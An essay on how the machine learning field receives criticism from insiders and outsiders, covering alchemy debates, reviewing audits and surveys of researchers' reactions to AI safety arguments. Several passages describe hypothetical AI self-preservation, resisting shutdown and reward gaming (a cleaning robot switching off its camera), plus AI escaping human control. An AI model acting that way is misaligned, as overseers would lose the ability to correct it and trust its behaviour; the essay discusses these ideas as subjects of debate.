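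LeCun then posted that it was funny how people who think theory has magical properties dismiss "bona fide engineering and empirical science as alchemy", and linked to a talk making the case for deep learning as engineering. According to VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, it was unclear whether he was responding to Gilbert. If he was, he gave the outsider much the same argument he had given Rahimi six years earlier, including the examples of the telescope and steam engine, but in a dismissive sentence and a link instead of a full reply. The difference in effort is weak evidence of bias, because a prizewinner's conference talk warrants a fuller answer than a magazine interview. The consistency of the argument is more informative, and suggests that LeCun objects to the idea and not just to the people who express it.

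Gilbert replied that engineering has historically depended on natural science, as dam building depends on understanding how water flows. LeCun's argument is stronger here, at least for steam engines. Gilbert was more convincing when he said that LeCun's generation had fought to have its methods accepted as science, while many younger people at AI companies didn't care whether their work counted as science.

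Some insiders have taken up the word "alchemy" themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a May 2023 talk that training a neural network was "maybe alchemy", and seemed to find this exciting. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University gave a 2024 NeurIPS workshop keynote called *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*. Researchers can strongly resent the word from Gilbert and still be happy to apply it to themselves, which is how the intergroup sensitivity effect works.

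### How to criticise your own field politely

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, made many of the same complaints as McDermott and Rahimi, but took much more care over how they sounded. Both were machine learning researchers, and they wrote the paper for a workshop at ICML, another of the field's main conferences. They described four bad habits:

- presenting speculation as explanation
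- failing to find out which part of a new method makes it work better
- using mathematics to impress readers instead of to make things clear
- choosing words that suggest more than the results show

One of their examples is a famous paper that said batch normalisation works by reducing "internal covariate shift" but never defined the term precisely enough for anyone to test the claim. Other researchers went on to repeat it as well known. Another example is a series of more complex language models. A later team found that the improvements came from better tuning, and that with equal tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 did best. An experienced colleague also once told Lipton to put more equations in a paper, because equations tend to impress reviewers even when they are hard to follow.

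The last habit is the one McDermott had complained about. Researchers had used names like "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" for tasks that meant scoring well on particular datasets. Lipton and Steinhardt also objected to calling a program that classified pictures of skin cancer "dermatologist-level", since dermatologists have to deal with patients and conditions that the test didn't include. They criticised fairness researchers too, for using legal terms such as "disparate impact" as names for simple equations. These criticisms apply to what people could claim in 2018, and current models understand language far better than the models of that time.

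Lipton and Steinhardt devoted much of the paper to preventing offence. They said they wrote as insiders taking a critical look at themselves, "not as sniping outsiders". They praised the field's progress and thanked it for its intellectual freedom. They admitted to the faults they criticised, quoting their own papers, and took most of their other examples from established researchers they admired, to avoid harming students who couldn't easily answer back.

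The psychologists' experiments support roughly this approach, since listeners are kinder to insiders who seem attached to the group. It is also some evidence that researchers expect their colleagues to care who is speaking, since there would otherwise be little point in mentioning outsiders. The paper was well received. ACM Queue, a magazine for software professionals, printed a version under the heading *Research for Practice*, and so did Communications of the ACM, with Steinhardt's confessions intact.

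| | Complaint | Tone | Venue | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | AI's main goals are beyond digital computers | Scornful; questions Simon's honesty | RAND paper | Papert disputes his facts, arguments and competence; Oettinger praises him |
| McDermott, 1976 | Researchers mislead themselves with grand names | Harsh but joking | AI researchers' bulletin | Later researchers quote him with approval |
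| Rahimi, 2017 | Researchers don't understand their own methods | Provocative, then conciliatory | Prize talk at the main conference | Ovation; LeCun calls the charge insulting and wrong |
| Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018 | Papers claim more than they show | Careful and self-critical | Conference workshop | Two professional magazines reprint it |

Dreyfus, the outsider, got the worst reception, but the table shows several possible reasons besides his being an outsider. He was the only critic to say that the field's main goals were out of reach, and he accused named people of misleading the public. Tone alone doesn't explain the pattern, since McDermott was harsh too. But the insiders all asked researchers to do the same work more carefully, which is much easier to applaud than a proposal to stop.

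### How much the field criticises itself

When Rahimi spoke in 2017, Lipton thought such talks were rare. They are easier to find now. NeurIPS and ICML both have a track for position papers, in which researchers argue for an opinion instead of presenting a new method. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) covers 191 papers submitted to the two tracks, including 78 that the conferences rejected. It classes 143 (74.9%) as "reformist", meaning that their main aim is to change or improve an existing practice. Another 33 propose a new direction, and the rest describe the field or make predictions.

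Some of the titles are blunt, with one calling all current measures of the realism and variety of generated data flawed and another calling theory of mind benchmarks for language models broken. Yang and colleagues thought the tracks had, if anything, too few papers that did more than criticise, and recommended that the organisers ask for more that set out new directions.

The 74.9% is approximate, because a language model did the classifying. A person who labelled the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with it 81% of the time. That sounds high, but when three-quarters of the papers belong to one category, two people labelling at random would often agree as well. If the person used the four labels about as often as the model did, chance agreement would be

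0.749² + 0.173² + 0.058² + 0.021² ≈ 0.595

and the share of the remaining disagreement that the labelling avoided would be

(0.81 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595) ≈ 0.53

This is moderate agreement. It is enough to trust that most of the papers are reformist, but not to trust the exact percentage.

The pool also leaves out papers that the conferences rejected without review and rejected papers that their authors withdrew, because these aren't public. If harsher critiques were more likely to be left out, the remaining papers would make the field look more welcoming to criticism than it is. Because the tracks exist to publish opinion papers, the figure doesn't apply to machine learning research in general.

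In the audit by Yang and colleagues, reviewers gave reformist papers and papers proposing new directions nearly identical scores, averaging 6.24 and 6.29 out of 10 once both conferences were on the same scale. This suggests they didn't punish criticism as such. But Yang and colleagues did not test whether authors' identity affected a paper's reception, so the audit can't show whether reviewers favour insiders. Machine learning researchers could publish hundreds of critiques by their colleagues every year and still resent criticism from philosophers.

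### Mathematicians, biologists and journalists

When an AI company makes a claim about a subject, outside experts in that subject have an advantage in judging it. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing them, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom's site marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed.

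Machine learning researchers mostly took the mathematician's side. Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who had debated Emily Bender that spring, acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in the literature, but said finding them was hard. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and LeCun mocked OpenAI.

Insiders seem to have accepted an outsider's criticism here, but Bloom was correcting a plain factual error on a subject he knew better than anyone at OpenAI. Hassabis and LeCun also worked for OpenAI's competitors, so they may have seen the claim as another company's mistake rather than their own field's. Models have since solved problems that really were open, including much harder ones, but the original claim was still inaccurate.

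Biologists have made similar corrections with less effect. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025) describes a deep learning study that predicted what various enzymes do, and a second paper that found many of the predictions wrong. For example, the model predicted that a gene in the bacterium *E. coli* makes an enzyme for producing mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It also assigned the gene YrhB a job that researchers already attributed to another gene, QueD. If YrhB could do that job, bacteria with a defective QueD would still have been able to make the resulting compound, but they couldn't.

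The second paper also raises a more general objection. A model that learns from labelled examples can recognise new members of known enzyme families, but the biologists argue that it can't discover a function that none of its examples have. This objection is about how such models work, and it would be just as good if a machine learning researcher had made it.

The post's complaint, as its title suggests, is that people ignore such corrections, not that they attack those who make them. The experiments on intergroup sensitivity would not detect this, because participants had to read the criticism before they rated it. Outside the laboratory, a machine learning researcher may never see a paper by microbiologists. Outsiders could therefore have less influence than insiders even if everyone who read their criticism judged it fairly.

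Journalists depend on other people's expertise, and their mistakes are easy to use against them. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, overstated how much water a planned Google data centre in Chile would use compared with the local population, by a factor of a thousand or more. Andy Masley, a blogger, pointed this out in November 2025, and Hao acknowledged the error. The correction was legitimate and important, but it doesn't affect the book's reporting on how OpenAI treats its workers or makes decisions. Dismissing that reporting because of one wrong figure would be an attack on Hao's standing. Masley isn't a machine learning researcher, so the exchange is poor evidence of how the field treats journalists.

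Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are harder to dismiss as people who don't understand the technology, because they are computer scientists at Princeton University. They criticise hype for a general audience, most famously in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), and have also done the kind of checking that Lipton and Steinhardt asked for. In a 2023 paper, they compiled evidence that data leakage had affected 294 papers across 17 fields. Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into a model's training and makes its results look better than they are. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed to do much better than logistic regression, an old statistical method, but the advantage vanished when Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the errors.

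A journalist probably couldn't have produced that finding, so Narayanan and Kapoor's technical skill gives researchers a good reason to listen to them, apart from any loyalty to fellow computer scientists. Their criticism is also easier for machine learning researchers to accept because they can agree with much of it without admitting any fault of their own. Many of the leakage errors were made by scientists in other subjects who used machine learning, and much of *AI Snake Oil* is about companies that sell software for predicting who will commit a crime or do well in a job.

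## Complaints about safety from rationalists and from machine learning researchers

The safety complaint is that the field is building AI that people may be unable to control, and that this could end in catastrophe. Rationalists were making this complaint years before many machine learning researchers did. Most of the evidence on bias and hype comes from public statements by a few prominent people. The evidence on safety is better, because several surveys have presented the arguments to ordinary machine learning researchers and recorded their reactions in private.

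### Eight introductions to AI safety

Vael Gates and Collin Burns wanted more machine learning researchers to work on safety, so in 2022 they tested which introductions to the subject researchers liked. They contacted randomly chosen authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. About 28 of them read or watched the same eight pieces in a set order.

Five of the pieces were by AI researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman (a co-founder of OpenAI), Stuart Russell (co-author of a leading AI textbook) and Paul Christiano (a pioneer of training AI from human feedback). The others were by Gates (who isn't an AI researcher), Ajeya Cotra (an analyst at a grant-making foundation) and Joe Carlsmith (a philosopher).

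Participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table shows each piece's rank, with "=" for ties. *Alignment* is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Author | Subject | Liked | Agreed | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | How larger models differ in kind from smaller ones | 1 | 1 | 1 |
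| Gates | What AI researchers think about AI risk | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| Schulman | Common arguments about alignment | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Russell | Why capable AI with the wrong goals is dangerous | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Christiano | Current alignment research | 6= | not ranked | 4= |
| Cotra | Why alignment could be hard | 6= | 6= | 4= |
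| Carlsmith | Why AI might seek power, with disastrous results | 8 | 6= | 8 |

In their written comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or extinction, and wanted realistic arguments instead of speculative ones.

Gates and Burns concluded that machine learning researchers prefer technical pieces written for people like them, which tend to be by other machine learning researchers. The intergroup sensitivity effect would predict this, but participants could have preferred Steinhardt to Carlsmith because of his writing style or his claims rather than his membership in the field. Steinhardt writes like a machine learning researcher, and his posts mostly make a point that few colleagues would dispute. Only part of the last post is about risk. Carlsmith, a philosopher, argues in the style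 of his own field and reaches an alarming conclusion.

To separate the effect of the author from the effect of the content, researchers would have to show people the same text under different names. A bigger sample wouldn't be enough. If 28,000 researchers had rated the same eight pieces, the averages would be very precise, but there would still be only one piece by Steinhardt and one by Carlsmith.

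Two of the pieces don't fit a simple preference for insiders. Gates's talk came second, although it was entirely about alignment and catastrophic risk. But it reported the views of other machine learning researchers, so participants were partly hearing from their peers. Participants also probably knew that Gates was running the survey and would pay them, though Gates found them quite willing to criticise. Christiano's talk only tied with Cotra's, despite his standing in the field.

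The order is also uncertain. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and that a person's ratings of two pieces correlate at 0.5. The standard error of the difference between two averages is then

1.5 / √28 ≈ 0.28

and the 95% confidence interval extends almost 0.6 points either side. Neighbouring places in the table could easily swap in a second survey. Nor do the ratings show which piece changed anyone's mind, since people can enjoy an argument because it asks so little of them.

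### Ninety-seven interviews

Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, and recruited all but five from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

Of the 95 people who responded, 55 treated the argument as valid at some point in the conversation and 58 treated it as invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. Many seem to have been working out their view as they talked, which people don't usually do when they have already dismissed a critic.

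Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

Respondents didn't have to agree with the alignment argument to report a lasting effect, and those who hadn't accepted it reported one more often. Of the 47 who had called the argument valid, 21 (45%) reported a lasting effect. The other 21 people who reported one must have been among the remaining 35 respondents, or about 60% of that group. The argument may have been newer to them, or some may have come away with firmer objections.

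The sample probably makes the field look more receptive than it is, because researchers who think the subject is silly are less likely to agree to a long interview about it. Gates also tended to skip some questions when a participant seemed unconvinced or frustrated, which biases several of the other results. The skipped questions don't affect the follow-up, where everyone got the same questions.

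The interviews show that an outsider can get a serious hearing from machine learning researchers in a private conversation, but they can't show whether an insider would have done better, because Gates conducted every interview. Some participants already wanted the field to change. When Gates asked 41 of them how they would like their colleagues' attitudes to differ, 18 said colleagues should care more about ethics or safety.

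### Who misunderstands whom

Machine learning researchers have often said that people who worry about AI don't understand it. Katja Grace (2017) of AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked them about this. Most of the 118 who answered thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely from misunderstandings of AI research, and 74 described the misunderstandings. Many said that AI could handle only narrow, well-specified problems and that nobody knew how to make it general.

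Grace thought it would be shocking if she were right and the researchers were wrong about the state of their own field, so she tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had believed. But she suspected that researchers had also misunderstood people like her. Many of them assumed that nobody should worry about something decades before it happens, so when they met someone who was worried, they thought that person expected dangerous AI soon.

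In hindsight, Grace conceded too much. The respondents knew what AI systems could do in 2016, when they took the survey, but this didn't make them good at predicting the next ten years. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter, more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Grace's question was also broad, since "concerns" covered everything from Russell's technical arguments to newspaper stories about killer robots.

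Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how well AI experts know the safety literature. Of about 1,090 people contacted, 111 responded, mostly academics. Field asked them about terms including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with very different goals to adopt the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% said they had at most heard of it.

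Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (r = −0.23). Field suggests that much of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. That would be awkward for critics who accuse rationalists of not knowing the subject. But the correlation is weak evidence, because it accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion and because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

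The make-up of the sample could also produce it. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field was also on. They averaged 1.57 out of 5 for agreeing that people overstate the risks, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else, a gap of 1.45 standard deviations. Suppose they were also two standard deviations more familiar with the term. Mixing the two groups would then create a correlation of

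−(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.45 × 2) ≈ −0.24

even if familiarity and worry were unrelated within each group.

Researchers can understand the problem without knowing the vocabulary. Few respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many researchers therefore accepted rationalist conclusions without having read much rationalist writing.

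Field also ran an experiment within the survey, randomly assigning each respondent one of four readings. Three were warnings: an extract by Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy and a dramatic forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention catastrophe. Respondents found Russell's extract the most convincing, but no reading changed opinions by a statistically significant amount.

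The groups were too small for this to mean much. Only 87 people got as far as the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two readings in how convincing people found them, the true difference would have to be about

2.8 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.84

standard deviations. The intergroup sensitivity effect is probably a fifth to a third of a standard deviation, so Field's experiment would most likely have missed it. The texts also differed in much more than their authors.

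### A philosopher's book and a list of research problems

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the rationalists' main arguments to a wide audience. Bostrom argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Unless its makers got the goal right, it could cause human extinction.

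Some prominent machine learning researchers were dismissive. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main AI association when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5% said it was more than 25 years away or would never happen, and Etzioni concluded that experts didn't see it as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that asking people when they expect superintelligence doesn't show whether they are worried about it. Russell had already praised Bostrom's book, so opinion didn't split cleanly between insiders and outsiders.

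*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had a much easier reception. Its authors were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano, Schulman and Dan Mané, most of whom worked at Google or OpenAI. Their main example was an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or switch off its own camera if its reward depended on seeing no mess. They turned such failures into five research problems and proposed experiments on each.

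The worry about the camera is related to Bostrom's, since in both cases a system does what its designers specified instead of what they wanted. But the team wrote in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" that invoking extreme scenarios was unnecessary and could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. A researcher could work on reward functions for cleaning robots while thinking that Bostrom was completely wrong. The paper became a standard reference.

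This comparison has the same flaw as the eight readings. The 2016 authors had better credentials in machine learning than Bostrom, but they also wrote more technically, claimed less and gave their readers something to do. Gates's interviews suggest that having something to do matters. Gates recorded whether 55 people were interested in working on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, and almost all of those wanted to learn more first, or to have a more specific research question or better incentives.

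Insiders may also have carried outsiders' ideas into the field. Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger, points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that Amodei took part in a long discussion of safety strategy in 2013 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong. Amodei didn't work in technology at the time. In 2017 he praised Christiano for promoting clear thinking about the problem and tying it to current AI. If rationalists helped to persuade the people who later persuaded the field, they had more influence than the field's response to them suggests.

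### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky has no degree and little standing in machine learning. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will cause human extinction, and they want an international ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that developers don't choose a modern AI system's goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and it could end up with a goal that merely went along with good behaviour there. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek out energy-rich food, and people later invented calorie-free sweeteners. They also rely heavily on parables, the style that participants in the Gates and Burns survey disliked.

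Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works at OpenAI, responded to the argument itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people will have only one chance to get alignment right, because methods that work on weak systems may fail on the first system powerful enough to kill everyone. Barak expects capabilities to grow gradually, without such a sharp line between "before" and "after", so that developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems. If he is right, alignment looks more like ordinary engineering, where people make mistakes and fix them; otherwise, even a long record of successful fixes on weaker systems could mislead developers about more powerful ones.

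Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, endorsed the book although he was sceptical of its conclusion that the current path leads to extinction. He allowed that his scepticism might be a failure of imagination, and thought the proposals deserved serious consideration.

Neither man's response depended on the authors' lack of qualifications. But researchers who think Yudkowsky isn't worth reading are unlikely to write him a thoughtful reply, so published replies will make outsiders look better received than they were.

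### Credentials or evidence

Many rationalists think the field ignored them for years because they lacked credentials. When Gates and Burns published their results, some readers on rationalist forums suspected that researchers call an argument "speculative" or "philosophical" when they don't respect the person making it, and would call the same argument deep if it came from someone they admired. The participants' request to hear from AI researchers fits this suspicion well, because it is about who makes the argument.

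Machine learning researchers tend to object instead that the arguments lacked evidence or technical detail. One of Field's respondents wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extending a line on a graph and assuming the trend would continue, and one said that anyone with a "scientific brain" knows you can't do that. That remark is partly a criticism of method and partly boundary work. The complaints about graphs were presumably aimed at Aschenbrenner, and his time at OpenAI evidently didn't protect him from them.

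The researchers' explanation has considerable merit. Researchers in a field that advances by experiment can reasonably ask what result would prove an argument wrong, and in 2014 Bostrom had no systems to experiment on. But that standard is hard to meet when warning of a catastrophe, because the most convincing evidence would come only once it happened. Steinhardt describes an engineering approach, in which researchers study failures in existing systems and ask which will get worse, and a philosophical approach, in which they reason about very advanced systems that don't exist yet. Someone who accepts only the engineering approach will find most rationalist writing unscientific, whoever wrote it.

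Both explanations can be true of the same person. Someone might demand experiments from Yudkowsky but accept an informal argument from Christiano, believing each time that only the evidence mattered.

### The employees' letter

By July 2026, many of the people warning about loss of control were running the research. *Pacing the Frontier* says that AI development might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

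On 28 July, the letter had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter (267) were anonymous. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later gave the total as 1,324. Not all the signatories were researchers, but they included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Barak, and three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and Schulman).

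Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Rationalists were also pleased. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request, though he would have gone somewhat further. He noted that it was for mechanisms to use later, not for a slowdown now.

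The field may have received the employees' letter better than rationalists' warnings for reasons other than who was speaking. The employees asked for much less than Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban, and blamed competition between companies and countries, not their colleagues' judgement. Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. AI had also changed a great deal since *Superintelligence* was published. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, said in a comment on the letter that AI agents could now find and exploit flaws in real software. This is the kind of evidence that researchers had been asking for, though it doesn't show that AI will escape control.

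### Accusations about motives

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, was a harsher insider critic. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two researchers who stayed at the company, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. Their support is notable because experiments suggest that insiders who take complaints to the public annoy their colleagues, though two people can't represent a whole company.

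Other responses to the warnings were openly hostile. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes popular books about technology, called the rhetoric of Hubinger and others "deranged". He argued that they were really talking about a program that prompts a language model for its next step and blindly carries it out. Hubinger had worked with language models himself, but this experience didn't protect him from such hostility.

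Other critics attacked the motives of people concerned about safety. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston describes Twitter accounts accusing former employees and safety groups of running a paid influence campaign. He thinks industry insiders and political groups were promoting these accusations, though he isn't neutral, since his own organisation campaigns on AI companies' conduct. Rationalists had complained of being dismissed for knowing too little, but the people accused here plainly knew a great deal and were suspected of lying for money. The psychologists' experiments suggest that doubts about motives are harder to overcome than doubts about knowledge.

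Alexander wrote his October essay to answer such suspicions. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. He also shows that Amodei was worried long before he had a company to promote.

This is good evidence that the worry is widespread and that Amodei's is sincere. It doesn't justify Alexander's stronger claim that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those at companies, because he gives no separate figures for the two groups. Sincerity also doesn't rule out self-interest, since a chief executive can believe a warning and still find it useful in selling shares.

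### The statement on Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject the company's attempt to amass power.

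According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center also said that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The signatories come from several camps. They include machine learning researchers such as Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main AI association, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Soares signed, and so did Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against much of what rationalists believe. The list also includes Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible. Others are mathematicians, lawyers and novelists. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is himself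 a machine learning researcher, so it would be wrong to treat the statement as criticism from outside the field.

The signatures on the statement and the employees' letter show that some machine learning researchers agreed with each, but not how many disagreed or didn't care. The two also can't be used to test how the field treats insiders and outsiders, because the letter asks a government for help with a problem that all the companies share, while the statement tells the public and investors that one company is untrustworthy. A researcher at a university or a rival company could sign the statement without admitting any fault. Five of the letter's most prominent signatories are co-founders of Anthropic, who would be very unlikely to sign the statement even if they sympathized with the people who wrote it.

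The statement's choice of target reveals more about the safety movement than about machine learning. Its organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safety company. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the result as an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the movement that helped create it. This looks a little like the black sheep effect, with the movement judging Anthropic more harshly than its rivals because it had counted the company as one of its own. The organisers' explanation is also reasonable, since a company that asks for trust because of its safety record gives people more reason to check that record.

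## Whether the field is biased against outsiders or judging their arguments

Outside critics of machine learning have often been received less well than inside critics, but they have also often asked for bigger changes, as Dreyfus and Yudkowsky did. Critics also differ in what they know, how rude they are, whether they speak at a conference or in a newspaper, and how much evidence exists when they speak. Any of these differences could explain a worse reception, even if researchers ignored whether the critic was an outsider.

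The same differences can also hide the effect. Even a strongly biased field might have accepted Thomas Bloom's correction about the Erdős problems, because it was so easy to check.

If researchers reacted worse to a criticism from an outsider than to the same criticism from an insider, that would be the intergroup sensitivity effect. The reaction wouldn't necessarily be unreasonable, because who makes a claim can be evidence about whether it is true.

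### The case for discounting by source

A researcher who has no time to check a complaint has to guess whether it is right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how the critic's identity can fairly affect that guess. The numbers in this example are invented.

Say the researcher initially gives the complaint a 20% chance of being right, which is odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. Insiders make 60% of the true complaints open to them and 20% of the false ones, so hearing the complaint from an insider triples the odds. Outsiders also make 60% of the true complaints, but they make 40% of the false ones because they know less. Hearing it from an outsider therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5:

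insider: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%

outsider: 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of 0.375 / 1.375 ≈ 27%

The researcher ends up 16 percentage points less inclined to believe the outsider, even without disliking outsiders. But the result is fair only if the multipliers are fair. Someone who chose 1.5 out of annoyance with journalists would also arrive at 27%.

Philosophers have asked when people should doubt a critic from another field. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) discusses experts who judge subjects where they lack competence. One example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel prizes, who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical studies found no such benefit, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

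Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. People who realise they lack either should become less confident, unless they have a good defence, such as knowing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely work. Skills carry over best between similar subjects. In one study, specialists in American history were the best at interpreting documents about a battle of the American Revolution, but other historians did better than school students. By the same reasoning, a statistician who criticises machine learning experiments probably deserves more trust than a literary critic who does so.

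Philosophers disagree about how often trespassing is justified. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that critics can appeal to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but also need a good sense of when to defer and to whom.

Ballantyne's argument gives machine learning researchers some reason to doubt a confident philosopher, but it also applies to the researchers themselves. Answering many questions takes evidence or skills from several fields. Judging whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly, for instance, requires knowledge of statistics, employment law and how employers use the program. A machine learning researcher who confidently dismisses a lawyer's complaint about the program may also be trespassing. Ballantyne also warns that calling another field worthless is much easier than knowing that it is. Many philosophers from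 other specialties have told him that a famous puzzle about the definition of knowledge is a waste of time.

### When the discount is unfair

The critic's identity matters most when a listener can't judge the argument. Suppose the researcher in the example checks the outsider's evidence and finds it strong enough to multiply the odds by 20. Even if the researcher keeps the original multipliers for insiders and outsiders, the probabilities become 94% for an insider and 88% for an outsider, so the gap shrinks from 16 points to 6. It should shrink further, because the researcher was mainly using the critic's membership to estimate the quality of the argument, and has now examined the argument directly.

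Outsiders can check some of a field's claims without technical training. Ballantyne notes that Socrates could expose contradictions in what Athenian craftsmen believed without knowing their crafts. Dreyfus didn't need to write programs to see that progress in computer chess was behind Simon's prediction.

Outsiders can also know more than insiders when the complaint is about what a system does to people. Tao and Varshney discuss the sociologist Robert Merton's account of the idea that members of a community have special knowledge of it. In its strong form, the idea is that non-members can't reach the same findings at all. In its weaker form, members ask different questions. The weaker form is easier to defend, and it is enough reason to listen to the people a system affects. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by a program may notice an effect that no benchmark measures. The worker may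 still be wrong about the cause, so a researcher could reasonably trust the report of harm and doubt the explanation.

Insiders may also have a shared interest in keeping quiet. Researchers sometimes reason that if a complaint were right, somebody in the field would have made it already. With the invented numbers above, an insider who stays silent should lower the probability from 20% to 11%. But suppose that fear for careers and funding means insiders voice only 6% of true complaints and 2% of false ones. An insider's silence then multiplies the odds by

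0.94 / 0.98 ≈ 0.96

and the probability falls only to 19%. The silence is almost worthless as evidence, although an insider who does speak should still triple the odds.

Tao and Varshney describe research showing that early members of the nanotechnology field welcomed newcomers under a broad definition of the field, then narrowed the definition to protect their identity and resources when they felt these were under threat. If members of the machine learning field did the same, their opinion that a critic "isn't really doing machine learning" would be poor evidence about whether the criticism is sound.

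### Telling bias from fair discounting

Fair discounting and bias both make outsiders less persuasive, but their effects should differ when circumstances change. The table is based on the assumption that a fair listener doubts outsiders only because outsiders know less.

| Change | Fair listener | Biased listener |
|---|---|---|
| The listener can check the argument | The gap shrinks | The gap remains |
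| The outsider proves to be knowledgeable | The gap shrinks | The gap remains |
| The critics praise the field instead | The outsider's praise also counts for less | The gap shrinks or disappears |
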